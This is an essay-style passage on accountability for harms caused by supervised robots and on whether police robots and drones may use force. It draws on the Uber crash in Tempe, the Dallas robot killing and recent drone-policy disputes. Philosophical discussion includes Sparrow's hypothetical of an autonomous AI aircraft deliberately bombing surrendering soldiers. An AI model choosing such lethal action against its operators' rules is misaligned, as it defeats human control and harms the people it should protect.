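Making people accountable for their performance can also help. In another cockpit simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told students beforehand that they would have to justify some part of their performance. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than the rest. Students who expected to justify something else, such as their response speed, did not improve in this way. A department that judges its supervisors by how quickly they clear alerts should therefore not expect them to check more carefully.

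## Who is accountable when a supervised robot causes harm?

Supervisors may check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions, but this does not settle who should answer for a robot that has hurt someone. "Accountable" has several meanings, which often apply to different people:

- Moral blame: a person did something wrong and has no good excuse.
- Legal liability: the law makes a person or an organization pay compensation or face punishment. This can happen without blame, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.
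- A duty to explain: someone owes the victim or the public a truthful account of what happened, even if nobody did anything wrong.

After the patrol robot hit the child, the officer might deserve little blame, the city might owe the family money, and the police chief might owe the public an explanation of why one officer had so many screens to watch.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think a robot can cause a harm for which no person is to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. One of his examples is a robot dog, an advanced version of a Sony toy, that can change how it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around an apartment and injures a small child. His argument has four steps:

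1. It is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. With ordinary machines, somebody meets this condition. An operator who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do and answers for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer answers.
3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
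4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody had enough knowledge and control, and blaming anyone would be unjust.

Matthias adds that supervision can't always close the responsibility gap, because some machines have better information than their operators or act too fast for them. He also thinks society will not give up such machines.

The third step is the weakest. The maker of the robot dog could have predicted that a robot which experiments with its gait around children might hit one, though not which child or when. People often deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing who will be harmed, as when a company sends out a truck with bad brakes. Matthias replies that a statistical prediction doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. That seems wrong, since nobody needs a guarantee to know that a risk is too high. A gap can remain, but only where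 everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. The programmers could not control what a learning system would decide, and they may have warned the buyers about its limits. The commander accepted a risk in deploying it, but if the weapon really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to punish the commander for its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be held responsible.

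The argument depends on a degree of independence that no police robot has. Sparrow says existing autonomous weapons are more like artillery, which may land in the wrong place, and the commander remains responsible for using them. He also thinks requiring human approval for lethal force avoids the problem in the short to medium term. His worry about approval is more relevant to police. A fighter pilot may make the final decision but rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft, and Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the computer is wrong. An officer who confirms a face match is in a similar position.

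### Who could answer instead?

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for what happens in war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could voluntarily accept responsibility for autonomous robots, an arrangement they call a "blank check". A police chief could do the same for patrol robots. The public would then have someone to question and, if necessary, dismiss, and a chief whose job was at risk would have a reason to ask how many robots each officer was watching. But if the chief had taken every sensible precaution, the promise would provide someone to answer for the harm without showing that anyone deserved blame.

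Another reply is that blameless harms are nothing new. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a version of this argument by the philosophers Simpson and Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse although nobody was negligent, and society accepts this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would likewise accept robots if their makers keep failures as rare as is technically feasible and the risk to each person as small as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that engineers have established standards for a safe bridge, while the standard of reasonable care for AI is still disputed. The objection also applies to police robots, since there is no agreed limit on how many of them one officer may safely supervise.

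Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's main point is that there are several gaps, some of them older than learning machines. In large organizations, many people contribute a little to a bad result, and it can be hard to find one who deserves the blame. They distinguish four gaps, here with police examples:

- Culpability: nobody deserves blame for a harm. This is the gap that worried Matthias and Sparrow.
- Moral accountability: people cannot explain their own decisions to one another because opaque software shaped them. An officer cannot tell a man why the robot followed him.
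- Public accountability: an agency cannot explain itself to citizens because programmers or contractors made the important choices. The department refers questions to the vendor, which calls the answers a trade secret.
- Active responsibility: the people who build or run a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it. The engineers expect the officer to catch errors, and the officer assumes that the engineers have already removed them.

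This division is useful because closing one gap can leave the others open. A city could pay the child's family the next day without explaining anything or changing how it staffs the control room.

### Blaming the nearest person

After a disaster, people usually find someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the common mistake is to blame the nearest operator too much. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

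One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the computer handed more control to the pilots. One pilot wrongly raised the nose, which made the aircraft stall. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports nevertheless focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening.

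Elish does not claim that operators are innocent or that they are always blamed unfairly. For example, when the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, most of the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the error, and the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the software. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of unfair blame just after a sudden, well-publicized accident. She bases this on a few cases chosen to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common such blame is.

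### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

Elish opens her article with the Uber crash that Chiodo and colleagues also examined, and the crash is a useful test of both her idea and the responsibility gap. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, the test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat had much the same job as the supervisor of a police robot. Uber required her to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

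The most detailed account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It gives this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
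| 5.2 | Laser sensor detects an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; begins a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
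| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software tracked Herzberg for 5.6 seconds without classifying her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

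Uber deliberately included the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. Uber had designed the software to brake hard after the pause only if this would prevent the collision altogether, not just to make it less severe.

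When the one-second pause began, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg. It needed about 21 m to stop at the average braking force that Tempe police calculated for it on that road. If it had braked then, it might still have hit her, because brakes take a moment to reach full force, but at far less than 39 mph.

Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but the companies had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. They told investigators that the two systems' radars might interfere and that the brakes could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's later simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

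The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the center console, and records showed it was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes.

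The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. The car was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. If the operator could see Herzberg by then and took 2.5 seconds to notice, understand and decide, like the officer in the earlier example, the car would have stopped about 2 m short.

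But Uber had done little to keep its operators attentive. It had reduced the crew from two people to one, and although a camera recorded the operators, managers rarely checked the video. This operator had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

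The NTSB determines "probable cause" but does not assign blame, and federal law bars its reports from being used as evidence in damages suits over the accident. Prosecutors had to decide for themselves whether to bring charges. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had the case because of a conflict of interest in Maricopa County, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. That November, Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) noted that Maricopa County prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge the operator. A grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no court decided what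 it owed them.

Uber's engineers had chosen to make the software discard the tracking record and delay the braking. It did not learn these worst behaviours on the road, so Matthias's gap does not appear here. By Sparrow's reasoning about existing weapons, the people who sent out the car knowing its limits would be responsible for the risk. There was also what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in active responsibility, because Uber relied on the operator to make up for unfinished software and seldom checked whether she did.

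Elish's concept explains the operator's punishment better than her conduct. She had a working brake and neglected her main duty, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But the crash had causes throughout the company, and although many people were partly at fault, she was the only one convicted. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief had told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault.

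### Suing the police in the United States

No comparable court case about a police robot appears to exist, so the likely outcome has to be inferred from general rules. A federal law, Section 1983, lets people sue when police violate their constitutional rights, but an accident is usually not enough. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court held that police "seize" someone under the Fourth Amendment only through means they apply intentionally. The Court gave the example of an empty police car that slips its brake and pins a passerby against a wall. The passerby could probably bring an ordinary injury claim, but the police would not have violated the Fourth Amendment. The same reasoning seems to apply to a patrol robot that hits a child by mistake.

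Officers who violated the Constitution may still have a defense called qualified immunity. It protects them from paying damages unless the right they violated was "clearly established" at the time, which usually means that earlier court decisions had condemned similar conduct. There is little case law of this kind on supervising robots, which helps supervisors who raise the defense. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), judges have been able to dismiss a suit on this ground without deciding whether the conduct was unconstitutional. The first suits over robots could therefore end without setting a precedent for later ones.

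Cities do not have qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), they are not liable under Section 1983 merely because they employ the officer. The victim must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Inadequate training can count as a policy if it amounts to deliberate indifference to people's rights, and courts usually look for a pattern of earlier violations. If a city had a written rule that one officer may watch five robots, the victim could easily identify the policy but would have more difficulty proving that it led to a constitutional violation and not just an accident.

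Most accident victims would therefore have a better chance under state law, where a negligence claim requires only carelessness that caused harm. States restrict these claims against governments in different ways, such as caps on damages and short deadlines. Many also protect policy decisions from liability, but not carelessness in everyday work. A court might treat the choice to give one officer five robots as protected policy, and the officer's failure to look at the right screen as carelessness. The case would then center on the officer's mistake, even if the staffing decision had made it almost inevitable.

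Victims can also sue the manufacturer, typically by arguing that the robot was badly designed, built incorrectly or sold without adequate warnings. The manufacturer will probably reply that the supervisor should have stopped the robot. This defense may succeed only in part. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal crash in which a driver using Tesla's driver-assistance system was looking for his dropped phone. The jury assigned about two-thirds of the fault to him and one-third to Tesla.

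Criminal charges are less likely, because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and usually something worse than ordinary carelessness. An officer who was dealing with another alert, as his department had told him to, would be much harder to convict than an operator whose phone was streaming television.

### Who answers for the injured child?

Suppose the robot that hit the child was one of five that the officer was supervising, under a rule the patrol commander had written. A month earlier, the department had installed an update that raised the robots' top speed from 1 m/s to 3 m/s so that they could cover more ground. The vendor's tests had shown that the software was slow to detect small children coming out from between parked cars. The vendor mentioned this deep in the release notes, which nobody at the department read. Two other supervisors had reported near-misses to the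 commander. When the robot turned, the officer was handling an alert about a fight, which the department's procedure required him to treat as urgent.

| | What they knew | What they could change | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | He could not watch five feeds at once, but he did not know about the child | Which screen he watched; almost nothing in the last 2 seconds | Whether he followed the procedure and reported problems |
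| Commander | The staffing rule and both near-misses | The number of robots per officer, their routes and hours | Keeping the rule after two warnings |
| Agency | The new speed; it could have learned of the test results | The speed limit, training and whether to use the robots there at all | Installing the update without checking it; explaining and compensating |
| Vendor | The weakness in detecting small children | The software, the brakes, the top speed and the warning | Offering a higher speed despite the weakness, with an obscure warning |

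On these facts the officer deserves the least blame. To look at the right screen, he would have had to neglect an alert that seemed more serious, and with the robot moving at 3 m/s, he might have been too late anyway. The commander and the vendor each had a specific warning and time to act on it. The agency should have had someone check the release notes before it tripled the speed of a heavy machine among pedestrians.

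The law would probably divide responsibility differently. A civil rights suit would face the same problem as one over the police car that slipped its brake. The family could bring a negligence claim against the city, if state law allows it, and a product claim against the vendor. The commander, who arguably did more wrong than the officer, might never personally pay anything. Only the agency could give the family a full account of the near-misses and the staffing rule, and only if it had kept reliable logs.

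Small changes to the facts would shift the blame. If the officer had been watching a film, his case would be much closer to that of the operator in Tempe. If the vendor had hidden its test results, the agency would have a better excuse. If instead the robots had moved at 1 m/s, thorough tests had found no weakness, the department had set its staffing rule after realistic trials, and a rare fault had still injured the child, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. The family would still need money for medical care and would still be owed an explanation, so the other two kinds of accountability should apply even when nobody is culpable.

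### England and Wales

The same family would have a simpler claim in England or Wales. Under the Police Act 1996, a chief constable is liable for wrongful acts officers commit in the course of their duties, and damages come from police funds. The family would not need to show that a policy caused the harm, and officers there have no equivalent of qualified immunity.

To be liable, the police must still have been negligent. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer on a busy shopping street, and in the struggle the men fell on a 76-year-old passerby. The UK Supreme Court held that the officers owed her a duty of care and had breached it. The judges distinguished between harm that police cause, to which ordinary negligence rules apply, and harm that they fail to prevent, for which they are usually not liable. If a police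 robot ran into a child, the police would presumably have caused the harm, although their lawyer might argue that the officer supervising the robot only failed to prevent it.

Britain has also tried to address something like the moral crumple zone in its law on self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an authorized car drives itself and makes the company behind the system responsible instead. The protection applies only to cars that can drive safely without a person monitoring them, so it would not have covered the operator in Tempe. The Act does not cover patrol robots on sidewalks either, but a similar division of responsibility would make sense for police. A vendor that says its robot needs a supervisor to be safe should have to show that a supervisor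 can do the job, and a vendor that says no supervisor is needed should be responsible for how the robot moves.

### What courts have not decided

American courts have not settled how the idea of an intentional seizure applies to a robot that acts by itself. In the earlier example, the department set its robot to close exits during an alarm, and the robot trapped a bystander running from gunfire. The department intended the robot to block people, but nobody chose to block him. A judge could treat the robot as a roadblock, which police set up on purpose, or as an accident like the car with the slipped brake. Police dogs may be the closest comparison, since they also act partly by themselves.

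It is also unclear how many robots one officer can supervise before the staffing amounts to deliberate indifference. A city that assigned one officer to supervise 40 fast robots after several injuries would have a hard time defending itself, but nobody can say whether five would be too many. Courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product under product liability law, which could matter a great deal if the robot's wheels and brakes worked and the only defect came from a software update.

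## Should police robots be allowed to use force?

The patrol robot hit the child by accident. Police could also equip a robot to hurt people on purpose, with explosives, a gun, electric shocks or pepper spray. The main dispute is whether an officer should be able to use such a weapon by remote control. Hardly anyone in the debate wants software to decide when to use one.

### The standards for police officers

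The main international standards are a UN code of conduct from 1979 and the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms from 1990. Neither is a treaty, but both help to interpret the right to life, which treaties protect. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) draws three requirements from them, and a killing by police must meet all three:

- Necessity: officers may use force only if other means have failed or hold no promise of working.
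- Proportionality: the force must fit the seriousness of the offense and the legitimate aim, and officers must keep the harm to a minimum.
- Last resort: officers may intentionally kill only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life.

American constitutional law is more permissive. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), police had stopped a diabetic man who hurried out of a shop because he needed sugar, and they injured him while he was handcuffed. The Supreme Court held that force during a stop or arrest must be "objectively reasonable" from the perspective of an officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. Judges consider how serious the suspected crime is, whether the person poses an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he is resisting or fleeing. They also take into account that officers often have to make split-second judgments.

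This test does not require officers to exhaust every alternative before using force. But in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Court told judges to consider the whole encounter, not just the moment of danger. A judge could therefore ask why police sent in an armed robot and whether the officer had a reason to fire its weapon.

### A machine with no life to defend

Suppose a man attacks the patrol robot with a hammer. If he attacked an officer that way, the officer could reasonably fear for his life and might be justified in shooting. But the man can only break the robot, and the officer supervising it is miles away. Unless the man threatens somebody else, shooting him would protect only property, which none of these standards allows.

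Officers often justify shootings by saying they feared for their lives. An officer who acts through a robot can rarely say this, so the justification must usually be a threat to someone else. Police can reply that if the robot does nothing, officers will have to go in and face the danger. That is a good reason if someone inside is bleeding to death, but a much weaker one if the suspect is alone in a locked building and police could wait until morning.

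Christian Enemark, a scholar of international relations, examines this kind of officer in *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing* (2021). He calls the officer "tele-present", meaning present at the scene through a drone, and focuses on how distance changes risk and perception. Because the officer is safe, he has less excuse for a hasty decision, but he sees only what the camera shows, after a delay, and may not hear a man say that he is putting the gun down. If a department wants courts to excuse the officer's mistakes because his view was poor, it would have to explain why he didn't wait for a better one.

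### Why the rules are stricter than in war

Soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters because of who they are, without waiting for each one to become a threat. Police have a duty to protect the public, including suspects. A UN report that examined drone strikes on gangs in Haiti said the "sole objective" of police operations against individuals should be to arrest and detain them, according to Reuters' *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds* (2026).

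"Proportionality" also means something different in policing than in war. Military commanders weigh the harm they expect to cause civilians against the military advantage, and the deaths of enemy fighters do not count against the attack. Police have to count harm to the suspect. A weapon could therefore comply with the laws of war and still be unlawful for police to use, which is a reason to be careful about applying arguments about military robots to police robots.

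### Dallas, 2016

On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at a protest in Dallas, then took cover in a college building. Police negotiated with him for hours and exchanged gunfire. According to the police chief, David Brown, Johnson said he had planted bombs, although searches of the area found none. Officers then put about a pound of plastic explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and detonated the charge, killing him. Brown said that any other option would have exposed his officers to grave danger. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers involved.

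In Dallas, officers decided to kill the suspect and teleoperated the robot throughout. The case is therefore a precedent for using force at a distance, but it is not evidence of how well software would make that decision. Many people remember it as the first killing by a police robot, which makes it sound as if the robot acted autonomously.

By the standards above, police had a strong case that Johnson was dangerous and a more debatable one that they had run out of alternatives. He had killed five people, was still armed and would not surrender. But he was cornered, and a robot that could deliver explosives might have delivered tear gas instead. Brown said his team improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. That means nobody had tested the method or written rules for it.

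### San Francisco, 2022

San Francisco tried to write such rules in advance. Its police needed approval for their military-style equipment, including remotely controlled robots. An early draft of the policy barred officers from using robots as force against any person, but the police removed that line and proposed letting robots kill when the public or officers faced an imminent risk of death and no other type of force was as good an option.

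On November 29, 2022, the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. An amendment required officers to try other force or de-escalation first, or to conclude that neither would work, and let only a few senior officers authorize a killing. The police said they had no plans to arm robots with guns but might equip them with explosive charges. A week later, after protests, the Board barred lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

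The conditions were fairly close to the UN's last-resort rule and stricter than anything Dallas had in place. Their weakness was that the officers who wanted to use the robot would also judge whether anything else could work. Supervisors changed their votes that week because of public opposition, not new facts, so neither vote is good evidence about whether the policy would have saved lives.

### The case against autonomous force

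Human Rights Watch and Christof Heyns, the late UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reject weapons that choose and attack people without meaningful human control, but they do not object to every remotely operated weapon. Heyns and another rapporteur, Maina Kiai, wrote in 2016 that police at assemblies should "remain personally in control" of the release of force.

Human Rights Watch examines whether a robot could meet each standard for police use of force. To judge whether force is necessary, an officer reads tone of voice, facial expressions and the situation, and software that recognizes a weapon in a video may miss all of these. The person may also behave differently because he is facing a machine. If he doesn't understand what the robot is doing and panics, the robot may classify his panic as a threat. Proportionality requires a judgment about the particular person and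 his state of mind, which takes more than calculation. And since killing must be the last resort, somebody has to try talking to him first.

The case for human control over the use of force is strongest at protests, where participants may wear masks or helmets or carry mock weapons, and a person throwing a punch may be defending himself. The UN Human Rights Committee has therefore said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons against people at an assembly.

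One objection is that human officers misread people too, and some shoot out of fear or anger. Human Rights Watch accepts that a machine would feel neither, but points out that it would also lack the natural human reluctance to kill. Its predictions about technology are less secure. For example, it sees little prospect of a machine that could defuse a standoff, but software can already hold a fluent conversation. Nobody has shown that software can calm an armed person, though, and a police department should want evidence of that before arming a robot.

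Their argument from dignity does not depend on such predictions. They argue that a machine that kills a person because sensor readings fit a profile treats him as a set of data points and cannot understand what a life is worth, even if it makes fewer mistakes than officers. Some people will find this argument decisive, but others would rather face the more accurate machine, and it is hard to say they are wrong.

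Autonomy is also less useful in policing than in war. Missile defense systems such as Patriot need automatic fire because people are sometimes too slow. Most police standoffs last minutes or hours, so an officer has time to decide. The exception is a gunman who is already shooting, but even the companies that sell drones for that emergency say that people fly them.

### The case against any armed police robot

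The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) go further and oppose arming police robots even if officers make every decision. *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) states the foundation's position that cities should not buy weaponized robots or drones, and that police should not be able to turn general-purpose ones into weapons. The second part matters because the Dallas robot was not a weapon until officers put explosives on it.

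One reason not to allow it is that distance may make officers too willing to use force. In 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*, Guariglia says that an officer who draws a gun has to confront the fact that he is facing another human being, and that pressing a button would be much less of an emotional and physical burden. This is plausible but unproven. Some US Air Force drone crews develop post-traumatic stress after killing people thousands of miles away, so distance does not remove the emotional burden entirely. But those crews often watch a target for days, while a police officer might see the suspect for only a minute.

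A second reason is that police tend to find new uses for equipment they bought for emergencies. Departments created SWAT teams (heavily armed tactical units) largely for sieges, snipers and hostage-takers. In *War Comes Home* (2014), the ACLU examined more than 800 SWAT deployments and found that only 7% were for hostage, barricade or active-shooter situations, while 79% were to search homes. The agencies were not a random sample, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Police could similarly buy armed robots for rare sieges and later use them in routine drug searches.

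Supporters of a complete ban should admit that if a gunman is killing people behind a door that no officer can get through alive, the ban rules out the one tool that might stop him. They can reply that such cases are extremely rare, and that a rule should also reflect the harm armed robots would do to people in ordinary cases.

### A pause instead of a ban

The Policing Project, based at New York University's law school, wants a moratorium on robotic force, both lethal and less-lethal. Less-lethal force, such as electric shocks or pepper spray, is not meant to kill but sometimes does. The moratorium would cover weapons on robots, any other use of a robot that is likely to injure someone, and physical threats.

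The Policing Project gives two reasons against arming police robots now. Police face too little oversight and have too much protection from liability for the risk to be acceptable, and researchers know too little about how armed robots affect people. A task force could study the machines on the market, set standards for safety and accuracy, and consult the communities where police would be most likely to use them. It could also recommend removing immunity for injuries caused by carelessness.

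Both supporters and opponents of armed police robots have a reason to support a moratorium. If a badly regulated robot injures somebody, the public could turn against all police robots, including those for search and rescue, and supporters could lose the technology altogether. Opponents fear that regulation would legitimize the weapons, but without it little prevents a department from using them. Waiting also seems unlikely to do much harm. According to the Policing Project, American police have not killed anyone with a robot since Dallas, which suggests that emergencies of that kind are rare or that officers have found other ways to handle them.

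The main weakness of the pause is its vague end date. "Until police accountability improves" could mean never, so a police chief could reasonably suspect that the pause is really a permanent ban. A task force with a deadline and published criteria would address this concern.

The framework also covers force without weapons. A police robot should not deliberately touch a person without consent or obstruct their movement, except to protect them in a search and rescue operation or to keep people away from a hazard. This rule would forbid the earlier robot from closing an alley to everyone who runs. It might allow a robot to keep a bystander away from a gunman, if a gunman counts as a hazard, so someone would still have to define "hazard".

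### The case for remote force in an emergency

San Francisco's police wanted to use lethal robots only as a last resort, and the best argument for their position is a comparison with snipers. Police already shoot hostage-takers from a distance, and most people accept this if it is the only way to save the hostage. Like a robot's operator, the sniper is in little danger and sees the target through a lens. If an officer may kill a hostage-taker with a rifle from across the street, it is hard to explain why he may not do it through a robot in the corridor, provided he can see just as well and decides just as carefully. Refusing to allow the robot would mean that a hostage or an officer dies because of the type of equipment.

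This argument seems right about the single case, because distance alone cannot make a justified killing wrong. But the comparison also means that the robot would have to match a sniper's control over who gets hit. Police train snipers for years on one weapon and know roughly where the bullet will go. An explosive charge kills anyone close enough, and a robot's camera may not show who is behind the door. Policing Project adds that weapons can misfire and that the system, unlike a rifle, could be hacked.

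The comparison also holds only while armed robots are used as rarely as police snipers fire. Snipers need long training and the right position, which keeps their shots rare even without rules. A drone that any trained pilot can launch from a desk has no such limits, so written rules alone would have to keep its use rare.

### Can a robot afford to wait?

Another argument is that robots could make police gentler. An officer who thinks a man is reaching for a gun may shoot first, because waiting to make sure could get the officer killed. A robot can wait to see whether the object is a gun or a phone, since if the man shoots, the city loses a machine rather than an officer. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a similar argument for military robots, which do not need to protect themselves when it is unclear whether someone is a threat. In policing, this restraint could prevent one of the most common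 kinds of mistaken shooting, that of people who turn out to be unarmed.

This argument is good, but it mostly supports sending an unarmed robot. A robot that can safely stand in front of a frightened man can carry a camera, a loudspeaker and a telephone, and it doesn't need a weapon to find out what he is holding. To justify arming it, police must show that someone else would be in danger while the robot waits.

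Waiting makes sense in a siege when a man is alone in a locked building, but it can be fatal when there are wounded people inside with him. At a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers, and officers took 77 minutes to get close enough to kill him.

Police will not necessarily wait just because a robot allows them to. Unless a department writes that restraint into its rules, officers may use the robot more readily because it puts none of them at risk. Chicago's experience with Tasers, a brand of electric shock weapon, is a warning. In 2010, the city's police issued them to patrol officers instead of mainly to sergeants. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) found that the change at first brought a large increase in Taser use, with little reduction in other kinds of force. Officers' injuries fell, but the study found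 no evidence that officers fired their guns less often. Supporters of less-lethal robots hope that pepper spray will replace bullets, but the Chicago study suggests that police may instead use it on people they would not have shot.

### A manufacturer and a police manual

Skydio, one of the largest American suppliers of police drones, wrote in 2020 that it would not put weapons on its drones and would oppose fully autonomous lethal ones. Asked about this promise on a podcast in June 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said that he had "gotten some things wrong" and that it was not the company's place to tell customers what they could do. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) notes that the promise was still on the company's website.

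Bry was answering a question about the military, and he did not announce an armed police drone. Guariglia acknowledges this but argues that the answer matters for police too, because companies' own policies currently do more than legislation to keep weapons off police drones. That seems a fair inference, because a promise is a poor safeguard if a chief executive can withdraw it in an interview.

New Orleans is a Skydio customer, and its police published three versions of one rule:

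| Date on the manual | Rule on arming drones |
|---|---|
| February 7, 2024 | No weapons of any kind |
| June 21, 2026 | No weapons without the police superintendent's prior written approval |
| July 1, 2026 | No weapons or hazardous materials of any kind |

The June version was on the department's website around June 24, when the city council voted 4 to 3 to fund more drones for the French Quarter. A police captain had told the council in April that the drones were not armed. 404 Media reports that a local activist group noticed the new wording and began calling council members, and that the June version disappeared on June 30. The police said it was an early draft presented for review, and that they "are not and will not be equipping drones with weapons". They did not explain how a draft got onto their website.

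Both sides can find support in the June version of the New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2026), which has a revision date on its first page but no indication that it is a draft. It prohibits deploying specialized weapons against people at special events and protests, and the tactical uses it lists involve only images and information. But the paragraph on weapons does not specify which ones the superintendent could approve, or for what purpose. If the policy had taken effect, the superintendent alone could have approved arming a drone that the council had funded as a camera.

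Still, the rule is stricter than it was in 2024, which suggests that outside scrutiny works when people can read the policy. In August the council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drone use, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026).

New York's police already prohibit weapons on their robots. CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* reports on a proposal to make this prohibition permanent. The proposal would not apply to drones, which are cheaper and faster than robot dogs and are the subject of most of the 2026 disputes.

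### Drones that spray and strike in schools

Drones that can use force are already in at least one American school, though a private company flies them, not the police. Deltona High School in Florida began using a system called Campus Guardian Angel in fall 2026, according to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026). When a staff member raises an alarm, pilots in Austin, Texas, launch drones stationed around the school. The drones have sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and they can ram an attacker at up to 60 mph. The company aims to reach the attacker within 15 seconds and incapacitate him within 60.

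The rules the company describes follow the police standards surprisingly well. Its director of tactical operations explains in Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) that if a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, operators first try to talk to him through the drone's radio. If an attacker is already shooting people, operators immediately use pepper gel or fly the drone into him. The pilots are in no danger, but the threat to the students justifies the force.

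A "less-lethal" drone can still injure someone badly. A drone of this type weighs about two pounds, so at 60 mph it carries nearly three times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90 mph. Using one to hit someone who is killing children may be justified, but it would be terrible to hit a student by mistake.

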